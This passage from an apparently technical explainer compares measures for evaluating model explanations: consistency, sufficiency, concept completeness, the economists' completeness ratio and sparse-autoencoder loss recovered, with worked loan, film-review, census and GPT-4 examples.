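The two measures coincide when every explanation uses the same set of concepts. If every explanation states the values of income and guarantor, for example, it is true of exactly those applicants who receive it. For one input, both measures then equal the probability that an applicant with the same values gets the same prediction, which is the quantity that δ limits. Averaged over all inputs, this probability is the accuracy of a decoder that guesses each output as often as it occurs among inputs with that explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that this decoder's error rate is between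 one and two times that of the best decoder.

| Concepts | Accuracy of the best decoder | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5/8 | 17/32 |
| Income | 7/8 | 13/16 |
| Income and guarantor | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Like entropy, consistency reflects the guarantor's contribution, because it depends on how mixed the decisions are within each group. It also measures the model, because it uses the model's predictions instead of the correct labels.

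Dasgupta and colleagues estimated both measures for a linear model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Each explanation consisted of one or more words from the review:

| Explanation | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All the words | 0.00 | 0.00 |

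The ranking of the first three is plausible, but the zeros are wrong. The whole review determines the prediction, so both true values in the last row are 1. The estimator compares reviews that share an explanation, and it counts a review as 0 when no other review shares its explanation. This also tends to make the other estimates too low. In another test, Dasgupta and colleagues used each decision tree as its own explanation, which guarantees true values of 1. The largest tree, with 2,048 leaves, needed 4,300 examples before its estimate reached 0.9.

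Attributions have the same problem. SHAP is perfectly consistent, because its attributions determine the output. Yet its estimated consistency on six datasets was at most 0.03, because the exact attribution values almost never repeated. Cutting them to one decimal place raised the estimate to 0.95 on census income data but left it at 0 on a chess dataset.

More data doesn't always help. Dasgupta and colleagues describe two explainers whose explanations look the same on any finite sample, even though one has perfect scores and the other has scores of 1/2. Concept scores are also usually continuous, so exact matches are rare. Yeh and colleagues' trained decoder doesn't need exact matches because it learns from similar scores, but the result then depends on how well the decoder learns.

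Sufficiency also requires a way to tell whether an explanation is true of another input. This is easy to check for a rule, but it is unclear how to check it for a list of attributions. *DISCRET* (2024), which proposes a method for estimating treatment effects, therefore reports sufficiency only for methods that produce rules.

Greater sufficiency can make an explanation less general. For one 38-year-old in the census data, raising Anchors' precision threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 increased sufficiency from 0.95 to 0.98 but reduced the number of test records that received the same explanation from 2,364 to 53.

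The choice of inputs can change which explainer looks best. When Dasgupta and colleagues divided the census data into two groups with different shares of high earners, Anchors was the most consistent of four explainers in one group and SHAP was the most consistent in the other. A low score may also be due to the task rather than the explainer, since *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* finds that no explainer can be fully sufficient for some classification tasks.

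### Does the model use the concepts?

All these measures can be high for concepts that the model ignores, such as the payslip entry that always matches verified income, so showing that the model uses a concept requires an intervention.

To test each of their four film-review concepts, Yeh and colleagues added five closely matching phrases to the end of every test review. The average prediction score fell from 0.516 to 0.103 and 0.364 with phrases from the two negative concepts, and rose to 0.594 and 0.678 with phrases from the two positive ones.

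The model responds to these phrases, but this doesn't show that it uses the concept vectors. A phrase such as "awful in my opinion" may affect the prediction through other directions in the activations too. The concepts also rank differently by effect than by ConceptSHAP, since the concept that lowered the score most had a smaller ConceptSHAP value than the other negative concept. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the negative concept with the smaller effect may be better at detecting mildly negative reviews, and so may contribute more to the completeness score.

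*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) uses intervention to define the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that the model would return a chosen alternative output if someone set certain concepts to new values. For the refused applicant (0,1,1), the probability of approval is 1 after setting income to "verified" and 0 after setting only the payslip to "received". This measure describes the effect of the new value, and only indirectly how the original value contributed to the original decision.

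### Lower and upper references

The completeness score shows where an accuracy lies between chance and the model's own accuracy. Economists use a ratio of the same form to evaluate theories of human behaviour. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define a theory's completeness as

(E_naive − E_theory) / (E_naive − E_best)

E_theory is the theory's prediction error with its best parameters, E_naive is the error of a crude rule such as guessing at random, and E_best is the lowest error achievable from the same features. E_best is estimated by looking up what people did in identical cases, which works only with many observations of each case.

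They applied this ratio to three kinds of prediction. One was how much certain money people would want instead of a lottery, and another was their first move in an unfamiliar game. The third was the last flip in a sequence of eight coin flips that someone had invented to look random. The last column shows what completeness would be if the upper reference were perfect prediction, with E_best equal to 0:

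| Task | Naive error | Theory's error | Best achievable error | Completeness | With perfect prediction as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% | 35% |
| Games, set A | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% | 26% |
| Games, set B | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 67% | 33% |
| Invented coin flips | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% | 0.3% |

The choice of upper reference can change comparisons as well as scores. The theory of games looks more complete on set B than on set A when the reference is perfect prediction, but about equally complete on both when the reference is the best achievable prediction. The results differ because people's moves are harder to predict in set A.

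Yeh and colleagues' upper reference is the model's accuracy, which may be lower than the best achievable accuracy, so η can exceed 1. Consider again the model that ignores collateral when the correct label depends on it. Its accuracy is 7/8, but a decoder with all three concepts can predict every label correctly. The score is then

η = (1 − 5/8) / (7/8 − 5/8) = 3/2

If the upper reference were the best achievable accuracy, the score would be 1, and the score of income and guarantor would fall from 1 to 2/3. Using the model's outputs as labels removes the discrepancy, because the model is then always right by definition and so has the best achievable accuracy. η then becomes a special case of the economists' ratio.

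A weaker lower reference, such as a coin flip for the loan concepts, raises any of these scores that is below 1. The naive rule for lotteries predicts the expected value, which is the sum of the prizes, each weighted by its probability. Fudenberg and colleagues note that a cruder rule, predicting the overall average answer for every lottery, would make the theory look even more complete.

Loss recovered, the measure for feature dictionaries, is especially sensitive to the lower reference. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), *SAEBench* (2025) and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) all use the loss after replacing the activations with zeros as this reference.

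Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, show how much this can overstate a dictionary's quality. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from the language model GPT-4. By the usual measure, it recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss. But when the reconstructed activations replaced the originals, GPT-4's loss was about that expected of a model trained with 10 per cent of its computing power. The first figure is high because it compares this same loss with the very high loss caused by replacing the activations with zeros.

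A score can also be high because the explanation is flexible enough to fit almost anything. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) therefore fit theories to both real data and random but plausible data. They call a theory restrictive if it fits most of the random data badly. Cumulative prospect theory, which is 95 per cent complete for lotteries, also fits the random data quite well, so its high completeness is weaker evidence about human behaviour than it seems.

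The same test could be useful for concepts. The direction 4x1 + 2x2 + x3 has a completeness score of 1 for the loan model. It takes a different value for each of the eight applicants, so a decoder could recover any decision rule from it, including a random one, and its perfect score is not specific to the lender's rule. The three named features together would also fit any rule, so restrictiveness can't distinguish an intelligible set of concepts from an unintelligible one.

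Both η and the economists' ratio are also based on the best possible fit. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) calls this fitted completeness and proposes a probabilistic version that accounts for all the parameter values a theory allows, weighted by their probability. A theory that allows many badly fitting values then gets a lower score. A similar problem arises when a person sees only the concept scores, because η assumes the best decoder and the person may not know which rule to apply.
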